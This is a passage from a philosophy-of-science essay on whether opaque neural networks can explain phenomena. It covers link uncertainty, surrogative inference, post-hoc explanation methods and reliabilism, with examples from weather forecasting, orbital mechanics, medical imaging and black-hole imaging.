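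Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to find the right moves, then studied AlphaZero's choices in example positions. Afterwards, all four were better at finding moves that matched AlphaZero's. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, a habit AlphaZero never acquired.

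The study had four players, so it can show that such learning is possible but not how common it would be. It is also unclear whether the players gained an explanation or only a skill. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, and a player could raise it by developing a feel for the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The clerk who predicts the bank's decisions after watching ten thousand of them has this kind of skill. The test for teachability has the same limitation, because an AI system can pass it by learning from examples without anyone stating a reason.

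The players' comments are better evidence of explanation than their scores are. A player who says that the queen goes to c1 because White's pieces will do more on the queenside has given a reason for the move, and that reason could turn out to be wrong. Researchers could test whether players understand the reason by changing the position so that the queenside plan no longer works, then asking them whether they would still move the queen and why. A player who had only picked up AlphaZero's style might well move it anyway.

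The study seems consistent with the claim that an explanation has to show inferential relations, even though the grandmasters learned from moves that came with no argument. We think they understood the moves, and hadn't just learned to imitate them, because they could connect them with plans. They seem to have worked out much of the explanation for themselves, as people with their knowledge of chess can. A beginner who saw the same examples would probably need someone to explain why the queen is on c1.

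## Whether an opaque scientific model explains what it predicts

Much like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, a scientist who gets a forecast from a neural network has an output that is probably right but no argument for it. Suppose she trains a standard network on past weather, without building in any theory of storms, and tests it thoroughly. It correctly forecasts a thunderstorm over a certain town at five o'clock. Does she understand why the storm occurred?

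### Evidence for the link

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model can help us understand a phenomenon even if nobody can follow how the model works, provided there is strong scientific and empirical evidence for the link between the two. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and argues that it, rather than opacity, limits our understanding, even when the model is transparent.

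Sullivan's example of a transparent model is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of why so many populations are segregated by race. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though each coin would stay where it was with only 30 per cent of its neighbours of its own kind.

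Anyone can understand these rules, but they show only how segregation could arise without racist institutions. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of a real city needs evidence that people there move for this reason, and researchers took about twenty years to find even limited evidence of that. If they had found that institutional racism caused all real segregation, Schelling's model would be just as easy to understand but would not explain segregation in any actual city.

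Conversely, we can often ignore how a model works. Suppose a climate model has to calculate factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A programmer can write this as a running product or as a procedure that calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers, but a climatologist doesn't need to know which one the program uses. Sullivan accepts that we would learn little from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks we know more than that about neural networks, because their makers know how they trained and tested them, and saliency maps give a rough idea of what they respond to.

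Her main evidence is a comparison of three networks she considers equally opaque. One learned from photographs to tell melanoma from healthy moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and the network can help a doctor explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes. Nobody knows why many of these patients fall ill. The network also had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that someone had the test is little help in predicting whether they will develop the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks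 doctors' decisions to order tests.

The link is weakest for a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it could tell which was gay 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, which have nothing to do with that exposure. Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain why we can learn more about the world from some than from others.

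This comparison shows that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Equally opaque models may differ in how much they explain because of the link, and all of them might still explain more if they were less opaque. The factorial example doesn't show that opacity is harmless either. The climatologist can ignore the program's method because she knows what a factorial is, but nobody has such a short description of what a trained network calculates.

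What the melanoma network helps doctors explain also matters. A mole's appearance is a sign of cancer and a good reason to remove the mole, but it is not why the cells became cancerous. The strong evidence linking appearance to cancer would not help a patient who asked why she had the disease.

### Five conditions for understanding

Beisbart asks about the kind of understanding this patient wants. He considers a scientist in what he calls the "simple setting", who has trained a network and can interpret its output but has put in little knowledge of the subject. His account of explanatory understanding sets five conditions: she must have an explanation, it must be correct, and she must accept it, be able to reason with it, and have a justification for accepting it. He defines an explanation as an argument that leads to a statement of the event, contains nothing irrelevant, and meets a further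 requirement, such as including a law of nature.

Beisbart leaves the further requirement open so that the result would hold whichever account of explanation is right. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation needs a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern of argument.

If the network provides an explanation, it must lie in the route from the input to the forecast. Beisbart reconstructs this route as an argument, which for our storm would be:

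(i) The information about the atmosphere that went into the network is true.

(d) The atmosphere behaves in such a way that the network's function turns true information about it into true forecasts.

(r) Therefore the forecast is true, and there will be a thunderstorm over the town at five.

A good test record supports (d), so the scientist has good reason to expect the storm. Whether the argument also explains the storm depends on what (d) contains.

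No meteorologist would recognise (d) as a law of nature. It might break down into several assumptions, one of which is a law, but someone who has only trained the network can't tell. The input probably includes some of the storm's causes, such as moisture near the ground, but (d) treats all the inputs alike, so it doesn't identify which of them were causes. She could look for a mechanism in a description of the network's layers, but a statement such as "this layer combines neighbouring values" describes the network, not the air.

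Unification doesn't help either. Any network fits the pattern of (i), (d) and (r) if we insert its own function, and Kitcher's theory excludes such loose patterns. If we instead specify the function in the pattern, the argument covers only the kind of weather that this network forecasts.

Beisbart contrasts this with a conventional weather simulation, which also turns atmospheric data into a forecast through calculations nobody could follow by hand. Its programmers started from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how pressure, friction and gravity speed up or slow down each small parcel of a fluid. When we reconstruct the simulation as an argument, these equations are among the premises, so the argument contains laws. The same equations describe water in a pipe, so they also unify different phenomena.

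The simulation shows that Beisbart and Sullivan both think we can understand an event with the help of calculations too complex to follow. According to Beisbart, we lack a description, in terms of the atmosphere, of what the network does. The loan rule also supports him, since it is transparent but wouldn't explain why anyone defaults, even if its scores predicted repayment very well.

Many real forecasts combine simulations and networks. The storm network that Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues built starts from a conventional simulation, so the laws of fluid motion help explain why the air over the town was moist and unstable. But the step from the state of the air to the chance of lightning depends on the network, so the problem with (d) applies to that step.

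### What success can justify

The scientist could believe that the network contains an explanation without knowing what it is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where a party is when you don't. The scientist then accepts an explanation in a weak sense, and might be justified in doing so, since it would be surprising if a network forecast so well without picking up any real laws or causes.

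Beisbart does not object in principle to this reasoning for a network that succeeds across an extremely broad range of cases. He thinks present networks are too narrow and may succeed by picking up correlations. The weather networks he discusses date from 2021 to 2024, and one with a much wider range would challenge his view more strongly. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, urges caution even then, because where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same relationships in the data. We therefore can't infer which mechanism is at work from accurate predictions within the range of those data, even if a language model supplies a coherent story about one of them.

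The scientist will also find it hard to reason with an explanation she doesn't have. After thousands of runs, she might be able to guess which afternoons will lead the network to forecast a storm. The clerk who has watched ten thousand loan decisions has the same skill, which Beisbart counts as some degree of objectual understanding. The scientist could also rerun the network with drier air as input to find out what would have happened. But then she would be relying on the network for inferences she is supposed to be able to make herself, and any understanding would belong to her and the computer together.

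Meteorologists also need a computer to get a forecast from the Navier–Stokes equations, but they can do some of the reasoning without it. For example, they know that drier air near the ground contains less water vapour, so less of it condenses and releases heat, and a cloud is less likely to grow into a storm.

### The network that recovered Newton's law

One experiment seems to show that a network can contain an explanation. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of data on the motions of 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They did not give it the bodies' masses or the law of gravitation.

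The network considers every pair of bodies. A trainable component takes the distance and direction between the two, along with an adjustable number *m* for each, and returns an arrow **F**, which has a length and a direction. The other body in the pair gets the same arrow reversed. To find how body *i* accelerates, the program adds up all its arrows and divides by its number:

**a**ᵢ = (**F**ᵢ₁ + **F**ᵢ₂ + …) / *m*ᵢ

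Training adjusts the component and the numbers until the predicted accelerations match the real ones. Reversing the arrow builds in Newton's third law, that every force has an equal and opposite one, and dividing by *m* builds in his second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The arrows therefore act as forces and the numbers as masses by design. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already pointed out that the parts of such networks correspond to forces and their sums in classical mechanics.

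Next, a search program tested over a hundred million formulas to find a simple one that reproduced the arrows. The best was

**F** = −*G m*₁*m*₂ **r** / *r*³

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other, *r* is its length and *G* is a constant. Because **r** itself grows with distance, the force falls with the square of the distance, as Newton's law requires.

The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the trained component with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions began to drift after several months.

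This network did contain an explanation of the orbits that people can state. Beisbart calls the case "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had to put in most of Newtonian mechanics to get the law of gravitation out. He adds that the search showed only that certain numbers in the network matched the gravitational forces, and people had to interpret those numbers as forces.

Lemos and colleagues agree that the experiment worked only because of its built-in assumptions, but point out that nobody can discover a theory without assuming something. Beisbart's slogan is also a little unfair, because the assumptions alone did not give the inverse-square law. Newton's second and third laws would also hold if attraction grew with distance, as the pull of a stretched spring does, so the researchers needed the data to find it. But the slogan is right about how we know that this network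 contains an explanation, which is that people designed its parts to correspond to forces and masses. A scientist in the simple setting has no such knowledge about her network.

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a possible counterexample, a network that learned how a body moves under gravity with no restriction on the form of the equations. Its internal variables were combinations of the body's distance and velocity, and the researchers conclude that it captured the correct dynamics. Less theory seems to have gone into this network, but the researchers still made sense of its variables by comparing them with distance and velocity, which physicists already use to describe such motion. It is unclear how they would have recognised an explanation in a field with no theory to compare it with.

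### Other ways a network can help

Beisbart accepts that networks can help scientists understand things. They can reveal connections, which adds to objectual understanding. They can also form part of a larger model. Some climate models, for example, use a network to calculate aspects of convection but still contain physical laws elsewhere.

Scientists can learn more by running a model with different inputs than by reading off a single forecast. Beisbart discusses work by Knüsel and Baumberger, who used a machine-learning model of the Earth's average surface temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the human influence on the Earth's energy balance, but not when they left that influence out. If the model is accurate, this is evidence that human activity is one of the causes of the warming.

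This method can mislead because changing an input reveals a cause only if no other cause changes along with it in the real world. For example, removing the high-altitude ice from the storm network's input would probably lower its forecast of lightning, although that ice is largely a sign of the storm. Even when the method finds a cause, it doesn't supply the mechanism. Climate scientists learned how greenhouse gases warm the Earth from physics.

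Sullivan's best answer to Beisbart's argument is probably in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics. She argues that a model can help us understand something without itself being an explanation. It can induce an explanation by suggesting a hypothesis about the world, which researchers then test by other means. Most machine-learning models offer only how-possibly explanations until researchers have done this further work.

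Put this way, her view is compatible with much of Beisbart's, but they still disagree about what is missing. He points out that strong evidence that a network tracks correlations accurately can be enough to make link uncertainty low, but doesn't give us an explanation. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, suggests that the real obstacle is "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing what causal mechanisms lie behind the dependencies a network has found. On this account, networks are like phenomenological models, which have good empirical support but leave the mechanism open.

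Schelling's model describes a mechanism, so researchers knew to look for evidence of whether people move because too few of their neighbours are like them. Deep Patient doesn't offer a mechanism to test. To get a hypothesis from it about why someone will develop schizophrenia, researchers first have to find out which parts of the medical record it relied on, and that means making the network less opaque. Sullivan partly accepts this, since she says the importance of different features can matter for reducing link uncertainty. Opacity therefore seems harmless when the inputs and outputs already suggest the hypothesis, as they do for moles, but it is a barrier when the only clue to the hypothesis is inside the network.

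### Reasoning from a model to the world

All sides in this debate assume that scientists can learn about a storm by studying something that isn't a storm. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, try to say what justifies this. They also defend the inferential theory of explanation that came up in connection with the flagpole, and here they take a similar approach to models. They begin with surrogative inference, which is reasoning from a model to a conclusion about the thing modelled:

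According to the model, *P*.

Therefore *C*.

If a hurricane reaches New Orleans in a model, we may conclude that the real one will too. Here *P* and *C* are the same claim, but often they differ. For example, an economist may conclude that increasing the money supply would raise inflation from a model in which a larger money supply goes with higher inflation.

Most philosophers hold that these inferences depend on the model representing its target, through similarity or shared structure, for example. Khalifa and colleagues instead explain representation in terms of the inferences. On their view, a model represents a target if and only if scientists can justifiably use it to draw conclusions that answer questions about that target. Calling something a representation endorses those inferences, much as saying "that's true" endorses what someone else has said.

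The justification requires five entitlements, which a scientific community earns through research and criticism. Khalifa and colleagues illustrate them with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently studied:

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

Mathematically, these equations describe two quantities that rise and fall in turn. Ecologists use them to model predators and prey, including the lynxes and rabbits of nineteenth-century Canada.

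| Entitlement | What scientists must establish | Lynxes and rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusions answer the questions they are asking | Treating the rabbits' food as unlimited doesn't distort the answers they need |
| Characterisation | The parts of the model have a suitable interpretation | *x* is the number of rabbits, *y* is the number of lynxes, and β*xy* is the rate at which lynxes kill rabbits |
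| Measurement | Reliable measurements supply the model's values | The Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts are a good guide to the populations |
| Derivation | *P* really follows from the model | Both populations stay constant when *x* = γ/δ and *y* = α/β |
| No defeaters | No other fact refutes the conclusion or undermines the support for it | No epidemic is killing the rabbits |

For example, if α is 0.5, β is 0.02, γ is 0.4 and δ is 0.001, populations of 400 rabbits and 25 lynxes stay constant. In each period, the rabbits gain 0.5 × 400 = 200 and lose 0.02 × 400 × 25 = 200 to the lynxes, while the lynxes gain 10 and lose 10.

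The derivation alone supports no conclusions about animals, because the same equations can describe certain chemical reactions. Even when the equations are interpreted as describing lynxes and rabbits, they can fit the data so poorly that the rabbits appear to be eating the lynxes, as happened with some of the Canadian records.

### What a network's design can add

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, uses these entitlements to assess deep networks. He mainly criticizes applying a generic network to a scientific problem with little regard for what scientists know about the subject. This may be common. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that people who build machine-learning models for a scientific field mostly ignore that field's theories.

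Kieval grants that generic networks can have several of the entitlements. Running the network provides the derivation, choices about design and data processing can secure relevance, and choices about samples and input variables can secure measurement. But generic networks lack characterisation. A single neuron may respond to unrelated features, and many of a network's weights may not stand for anything in the world, whereas every symbol in the lynx equations has a meaning. Size alone isn't the problem, because in a linear model with thousands of inputs, each multiplier still measures how the prediction changes with one of them.

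The scientist with a generic network can therefore reason only that the network forecasts a storm, so there will be one. The lack of characterisation probably also makes it harder for her to notice reasons to doubt the forecast. If she doesn't know that the network relies on figures for high-altitude ice, she won't realise that an error in them undermines the forecast.

This leads Kieval to a dilemma. If surrogative inference requires characterisation, many successful scientific models don't represent anything. If it doesn't, and any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another counts as surrogative inference, representation becomes almost trivial. For example, if a farmer's knee always ached before rain, it would represent the weather.

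Kieval's solution is that scientists can characterise a network indirectly, by building their knowledge of the target into its design. The design of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, steers its estimates of the distances between amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) towards obeying the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If such constraints fit what scientists know about proteins, they provide some reason to think that the network has learned patterns that will hold in new cases, although they don't reveal what the individual neurons mean. Kieval concludes that networks represent their targets only when their designs draw on theory in this way.

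How much a model's design contributes to an explanation depends on the theory behind it. The triangle inequality applies to any three points, not only to amino acids. It rules out impossible shapes, which is a reason to trust the predictions, but it doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do. The network that recovered Newton's law had much more theory in its design, which gave particular parts the roles of force and mass. That comes close to full characterisation, which is why the researchers could extract a law that explains the orbits.

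Sullivan could accept most of this and say that a suitable design reduces link uncertainty by connecting the model to established knowledge about the target. But her melanoma example is a problem for Kieval's conclusion that only theory-based designs are suitable. She describes the network as working much like Deep Patient, and the link depends on what doctors know about skin, not on any theory built into the network. Kieval could reply that the network merely predicts well and doesn't represent anything. Even so, doctors seem justified in concluding that a particular mole is probably cancerous, so theory-based design can't be the only way to justify an inference from a network to the world.

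Khalifa and colleagues' emphasis on questions helps here, because evidence that justifies an answer to one question may not justify an answer to another. A network's good test record can justify the scientist in concluding that there will be a storm at five. To explain why, she needs a conclusion about causes or laws. She can get one from the network only if she knows how something in it, or in its responses to different inputs, relates to those causes or laws. She may know from meteorology that warm, moist air was rising over the town, and she can then explain the storm. But she could have given the same explanation if the forecast had come from someone else's network, or if she had just seen the storm at five.

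## From an explanation of the model to a claim about the world

Suppose the scientist with the storm network now has an accurate account of what it relies on, which is mainly low-level moisture and high-altitude ice. The network's forecasts are nearly always right. Oh and Jin argue that she still isn't justified in inferring that storms depend on either one, and that she wouldn't be even if the forecasts and the account were perfect. It is roughly true that storms depend on moisture but mostly false that they depend on ice, which is largely a sign of a storm cloud, and her evidence from the network is the same for both.

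### What the two checks compare

Oh and Jin use *f* for the function that describes the phenomenon. For our storm, *f* takes the state of the air and gives whether lightning follows. Training selects a model *h*\* that approximates *f*. An explanation method *E*, such as LIME or a saliency map, then takes the model and returns an explanation:

*g*\* = *E*(*h*\*)

The whole chain is

*f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*

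where each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. The explanation is a model of a model, so it is one step further from the world than the network is.

Scientists check reliability by comparing the outputs of *h*\* with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing *g*\* with *h*\*. But they want to justify a claim about the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Neither comparison involves that structure, so no combination of them can establish it, however strict the standards. A map of a network's circuits is more informative than a list of important inputs, but the extra information is about the network.

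An explanation can correctly describe how a model makes its predictions without identifying what causes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a fungus infects 400 of the 1,000 plants in a greenhouse, making all 400 ill and causing leaf spots on exactly those plants. A model is given two facts about each plant, whether it has spots and whether it carries the fungus, but learns to use only the spots. It classifies all 1,000 plants correctly, and an explanation method correctly reports that it relies only on spots. A second model uses only the fungus. It also classifies every plant correctly, and its explanation is equally faithful.

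| What the grower does | Plants that are ill | Spot model's count | Fungus model's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Removes every spotted leaf | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Kills the fungus, which cures the plants but leaves the spots | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Among untouched plants, none without spots is ill. If the grower removes all the spots, 40 per cent of the plants are still ill. She cannot work out which model describes the cause from the records of the 1,000 untouched plants, because both models are equally accurate on them. The models' explanations differ, but each is faithful to its own model. A grower who had only the spot model, and took its explanation to be about plants, would pick off leaves without curing any plants.

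### X-rays and the perfect model

Oh and Jin support their argument with three cases, each with a closer match between model and world than the last. The first case is real. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the X-rays and on radiographers' left and right markers. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so the networks could use a marker's style to predict the diagnosis. They lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where marker style didn't predict the diagnosis.

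The maps were faithful throughout, and they highlighted markers and cloudy patches of lung in the same way. Another study of COVID-19 networks, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, likewise found that saliency maps highlighted the lower lungs along with heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations. That study counts the margins of the heart among the clinically relevant regions, whereas Oh and Jin list the heart's outline among features that were not signs of disease. Settling such a disagreement requires knowledge of medicine and of how the hospitals collected the X-rays.

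Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but another misleading feature might predict disease at every hospital. Oh and Jin's example is the way staff position patients for the X-ray. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will then make identical predictions. Adding another hospital won't help, because by assumption posture goes with disease there too. Researchers could tell the models apart with a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but no such patient turns up by chance. They could instead edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or look for a ward that positions everyone alike. Both approaches require prior knowledge about disease and posture that didn't come from the model.

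Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that relies on no misleading feature and agrees with the phenomenon on every input. Two such models could work differently, one by steps that match the phenomenon's own and the other by quite different steps. If two scientists each form a belief about the world from equally faithful explanations of these models, the one with the matching model will be right and the other wrong. Since they have the same evidence, the first scientist is right only by luck, and Oh and Jin conclude that she doesn't have knowledge.

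This argument is less convincing than the one about posture. If a model is right about every input, including plants with their spots removed, it is right about what happens when the spots are removed. The fungus model in the table has this property. A faithful account of how its outputs depend on its inputs is therefore also a correct account of how illness depends on spots and fungus. Since Oh and Jin count counterfactual organisation as part of structure, the perfect model gets some of the structure right. It may still be wrong about the mechanism, such as how the fungus damages the plant.

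Oh and Jin could answer that nobody can know a model is right about every input without removing spots from real plants, and that such an experiment is evidence from outside the chain. But the experiment also tests the model's reliability, using plants that someone has interfered with. Their conclusion is safest if limited to the test records scientists usually have, which come from cases nobody has interfered with.

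Researchers could also build in the structure from the start by allowing only models whose parts correspond to the phenomenon's parts, as with the network that recovered Newton's law. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world, but they attribute this to the assumption its designers made. They add that the assumption constrains the model only down to a certain level of detail. A model that has to assess the lungs before it gives a diagnosis can't use posture instead, but it may assess the lungs by steps that correspond to nothing in the body. Oh and Jin are right about where the justification comes from, but they understate what scientists can learn, since the designers of the orbit network still needed the data to find the inverse-square law.

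### Findings and suggestions

Scientists who explain their models don't always claim to have found out how the world works. On what Oh and Jin call the strong reading, a reliable model and a faithful explanation together establish how the phenomenon works, for instance that spots make plants ill. On the weak reading, they only supply a hypothesis worth testing. The argument rules out the strong reading if a scientist has only the model's record and the explanation's faithfulness, but it leaves open whether she could establish such a claim with other evidence.

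Even the weak reading needs support from outside the explanation. The explanation of the COVID-19 networks included both lettered markers on the X-rays and cloudy patches of lung. We can dismiss the markers as a cause of infection only because we already know what they are for. According to Oh and Jin, a feature becomes a serious candidate when it fits earlier theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or leads to a test on the phenomenon itself.

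Someone who learns that the model relies on spots can guess that the spots cause the illness, that the illness causes the spots, or that something else causes both, and the model's explanation gives no reason to prefer one guess. With two inputs, the explanation adds little to what the grower could see by looking at her plants. It is more useful when a model has thousands of inputs and scientists don't know where to start.

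### Explanation or justification

Oh and Jin's argument may seem to support the inferential view. They hold that "the model relies on spots" leads to a conclusion about plants only together with other claims, and the inferential view requires an explanation to show such connections. They also adapt the phrases "reliable enough" and "faithful enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's "true enough". Elgin holds that whether a representation is acceptable depends on the larger body of argument or theory it belongs to.

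However, their argument is about what justifies a claim about the world, and nearly everyone agrees that justifying a causal claim takes background knowledge. A defender of the process view can accept the whole argument. On that view, *g*\* explains why the model classified a plant as ill, and "because it has spots" is a complete and correct answer to that question. The mistake is to give the same answer when asked why the plant is ill.

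The scientist whose model matched by luck has a true belief about the phenomenon, and it may give the right mechanism. If she wrote it down, a colleague with better evidence could use it as an explanation. But she lacks the standing to assert it or, in Brandom's terms, she has taken on a commitment without being entitled to it. So an explanation can be correct before anyone is justified in accepting it, though she doesn't yet have explanatory understanding on Beisbart's account, which requires justification.

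The argument does give the inferential view some indirect support. To tell whether "because it has spots" answers the question about the model or the one about the plant, we have to ask what would follow from it. If it is about the plant, removing the spots should help the plant, but if it is about the model, removing them should only change the output. A scientist who keeps track of these consequences won't confuse the two explanations, however similar their wording.

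### The case for post-hoc methods

Nick Oh argued in an earlier, more hopeful paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), that post-hoc methods can produce scientific knowledge even though they only approximate a model. In what Oh calls *mediated understanding*, scientists use an explanation to form a hypothesis, test that hypothesis on the phenomenon, and use the results and their knowledge of the field to choose better methods. Oh pairs this with *bounded factivity*, the idea that an explanation may simplify as long as scientists say where it stops being accurate.

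Oh's example is research by Lukas Klein and colleagues on pancreas tissue and type 2 diabetes. They trained models on images of stained tissue and used several methods to find what the models relied on. Accounts of the disease have centred on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The researchers turned what they saw into measurable quantities, such as the distance in micrometres from clusters of hormone-producing cells to the nearest fat cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. This suggested that substances from the fat cells might affect the clusters.

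None of this conflicts with the later argument, because the measurements in micrometres are facts about tissue. The model led the researchers to look at the fat, but the measurements now support the finding, rather than the model's record or the faithfulness of the explanation. They don't establish the cause. The fat might harm the clusters, the disease might bring fat closer to them, or something else might cause both. Oh calls these insights genuine contributions to understanding how the disease develops, which is fair if it means researchers now have a better-supported hypothesis to test.

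Another of Oh's arguments is weaker. Oh compares a readable model that is fairly true to the world with a post-hoc explanation that is fairly true to the model. Both simplify something complicated, so accepting only one seems arbitrary. But a scientist who wants to learn about the world has a reason to treat them differently, because the post-hoc explanation simplifies the model, not the world. The later paper makes the same point when it insists that *g*\* is only a model of a model.

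Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a more exact route from model to world. They accept that a network's individual weights don't stand for anything, but hold that the network as a whole can represent the data's probability distribution. If training minimises the average squared error, the ideal model gives the expected value of the outcome *Y* for each set of inputs *X*:

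*m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]

A *property descriptor* is a method that would give the correct answer to a question about the phenomenon if researchers applied it to this ideal model, and an approximately correct one if they applied it to a model close to the ideal. Their example is a researcher called Laura, who uses data from Portuguese schools to ask how pupils' marks in mathematics relate to their marks in Portuguese. Her network uses many other facts about each pupil, so she has to average these out. If *X*ₚ is the mark in Portuguese and *X*₋ₚ is everything else, the answer is

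E[*Y* | *X*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ]

where the average on the right runs over the values of *X*₋ₚ that go with that mark.

Suppose the only other input is how much a pupil studies. Among pupils with 12 in Portuguese, three quarters study little, and the network predicts 10 in mathematics for them. The rest study a lot, and it predicts 14. The average prediction is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 = 11. If half of all pupils in the school study a lot and Laura used that proportion instead, she would get 12, which is wrong for pupils with this mark. Many popular methods make a similar mistake by changing one input while ignoring its relationship to the others, so they test the model on kinds of people who are very rare. This may help find faults in the model, but it is a poor way to learn about pupils.

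Laura's real curve suggests that marks in mathematics rise with marks in Portuguese mainly between 8 and 17 on the 20-point scale. Freiesleben and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty from a limited sample and an imperfect model. Few pupils fall below 8 or above 17, so the true average there could be far from the curve.

This is an exception to the pessimistic view that we learn only about a model when we explain it. With a good enough model and a suitable method, Laura learns something about actual pupils. But she learns that marks in Portuguese and mathematics are associated, not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics. Freiesleben and colleagues say that such models generally represent associations, not causes. Oh and Jin define structure to exclude merely predictive regularities, so they can accept this result. In the greenhouse example, a perfect property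 descriptor would correctly show that every plant with spots is ill, but this wouldn't help a grower cure the plants.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe conditions under which a curve like Laura's would also show an effect. For example, it would be enough if the inputs had no causal connection with one another and each caused the outcome. Neither is true in the greenhouse, because the fungus causes the spots and the spots don't cause the illness. Nobody can tell from the model whether the conditions hold, because they are facts about the plants or pupils.

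### Trust without explanation

Reliabilists think scientists can often do without the explanation. Under Juan Durán's version, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes sound design and maintenance, expert assessment, and acceptance by the scientific community.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) apply similar ideas to the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that work together like a single dish the size of the Earth. The telescopes sample the incoming radio waves at only a few points, so many different pictures fit the data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. Astronomers trust a feature if several independent methods agree on it. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the methods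 largely agree that there is a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on the ring depend on the method, so astronomers disregard them.

Doboszewski and Elder would let opaque models join this process under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must track the biases their choices introduce. Researchers should first test the model on cases where they already have results to compare it with. When they use it beyond those cases, its results should agree with those of independent methods. If these conditions are met, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand that the model be explainable.

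They take a simpler example from the Hubble telescope's archive. Over 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in its pictures. A network trained on their findings then marked 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or about 68 per cent. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, but since scientists didn't confirm everything it marked, the process that deserves trust includes their checks.

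Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a good track record can justify believing a prediction. The two papers mostly concern different claims, since an image of a ring shows what is there, not why it is there. They also give similar warnings about structure that comes from an assumption. PRIMO, a method that learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes, produced a picture of the black hole M87\* twice as sharp as the original. Any detail finer than the telescopes can resolve comes from patterns in the simulations, and Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on it.

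Still, the example of posture shows that reliabilists may give up explanations too easily. A model that relies on patients' posture would pass every test on available patients and agree with independent laboratory results, but it would fail once a hospital changed how it positions people. A faithful explanation could warn a radiologist beforehand, since she knows that posture is not a symptom. Doboszewski and Elder could say that this counts as keeping track of biases, but then explaining the model is one way to meet their conditions.

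### Putting an explanation to the test

A remedy with a good record can still fail if no one knows why it works. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) gives the example of scurvy, which the naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century could be cured with lemons. The cure then failed unpredictably for more than a hundred years, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, which also made it possible to produce the vitamin cheaply.

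Boge and Mosig think explanations of models can lead to discoveries like this, but only if researchers treat them as scientific explanations and test them. A test has to use new evidence that the proposed explanation predicts and its rivals don't. To measure how well a hypothesis *H* explains a piece of evidence *e*, they use a formula from Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger:

power = [P(*H* | *e*) − P(*H* | not-*e*)] / [P(*H* | *e*) + P(*H* | not-*e*)]

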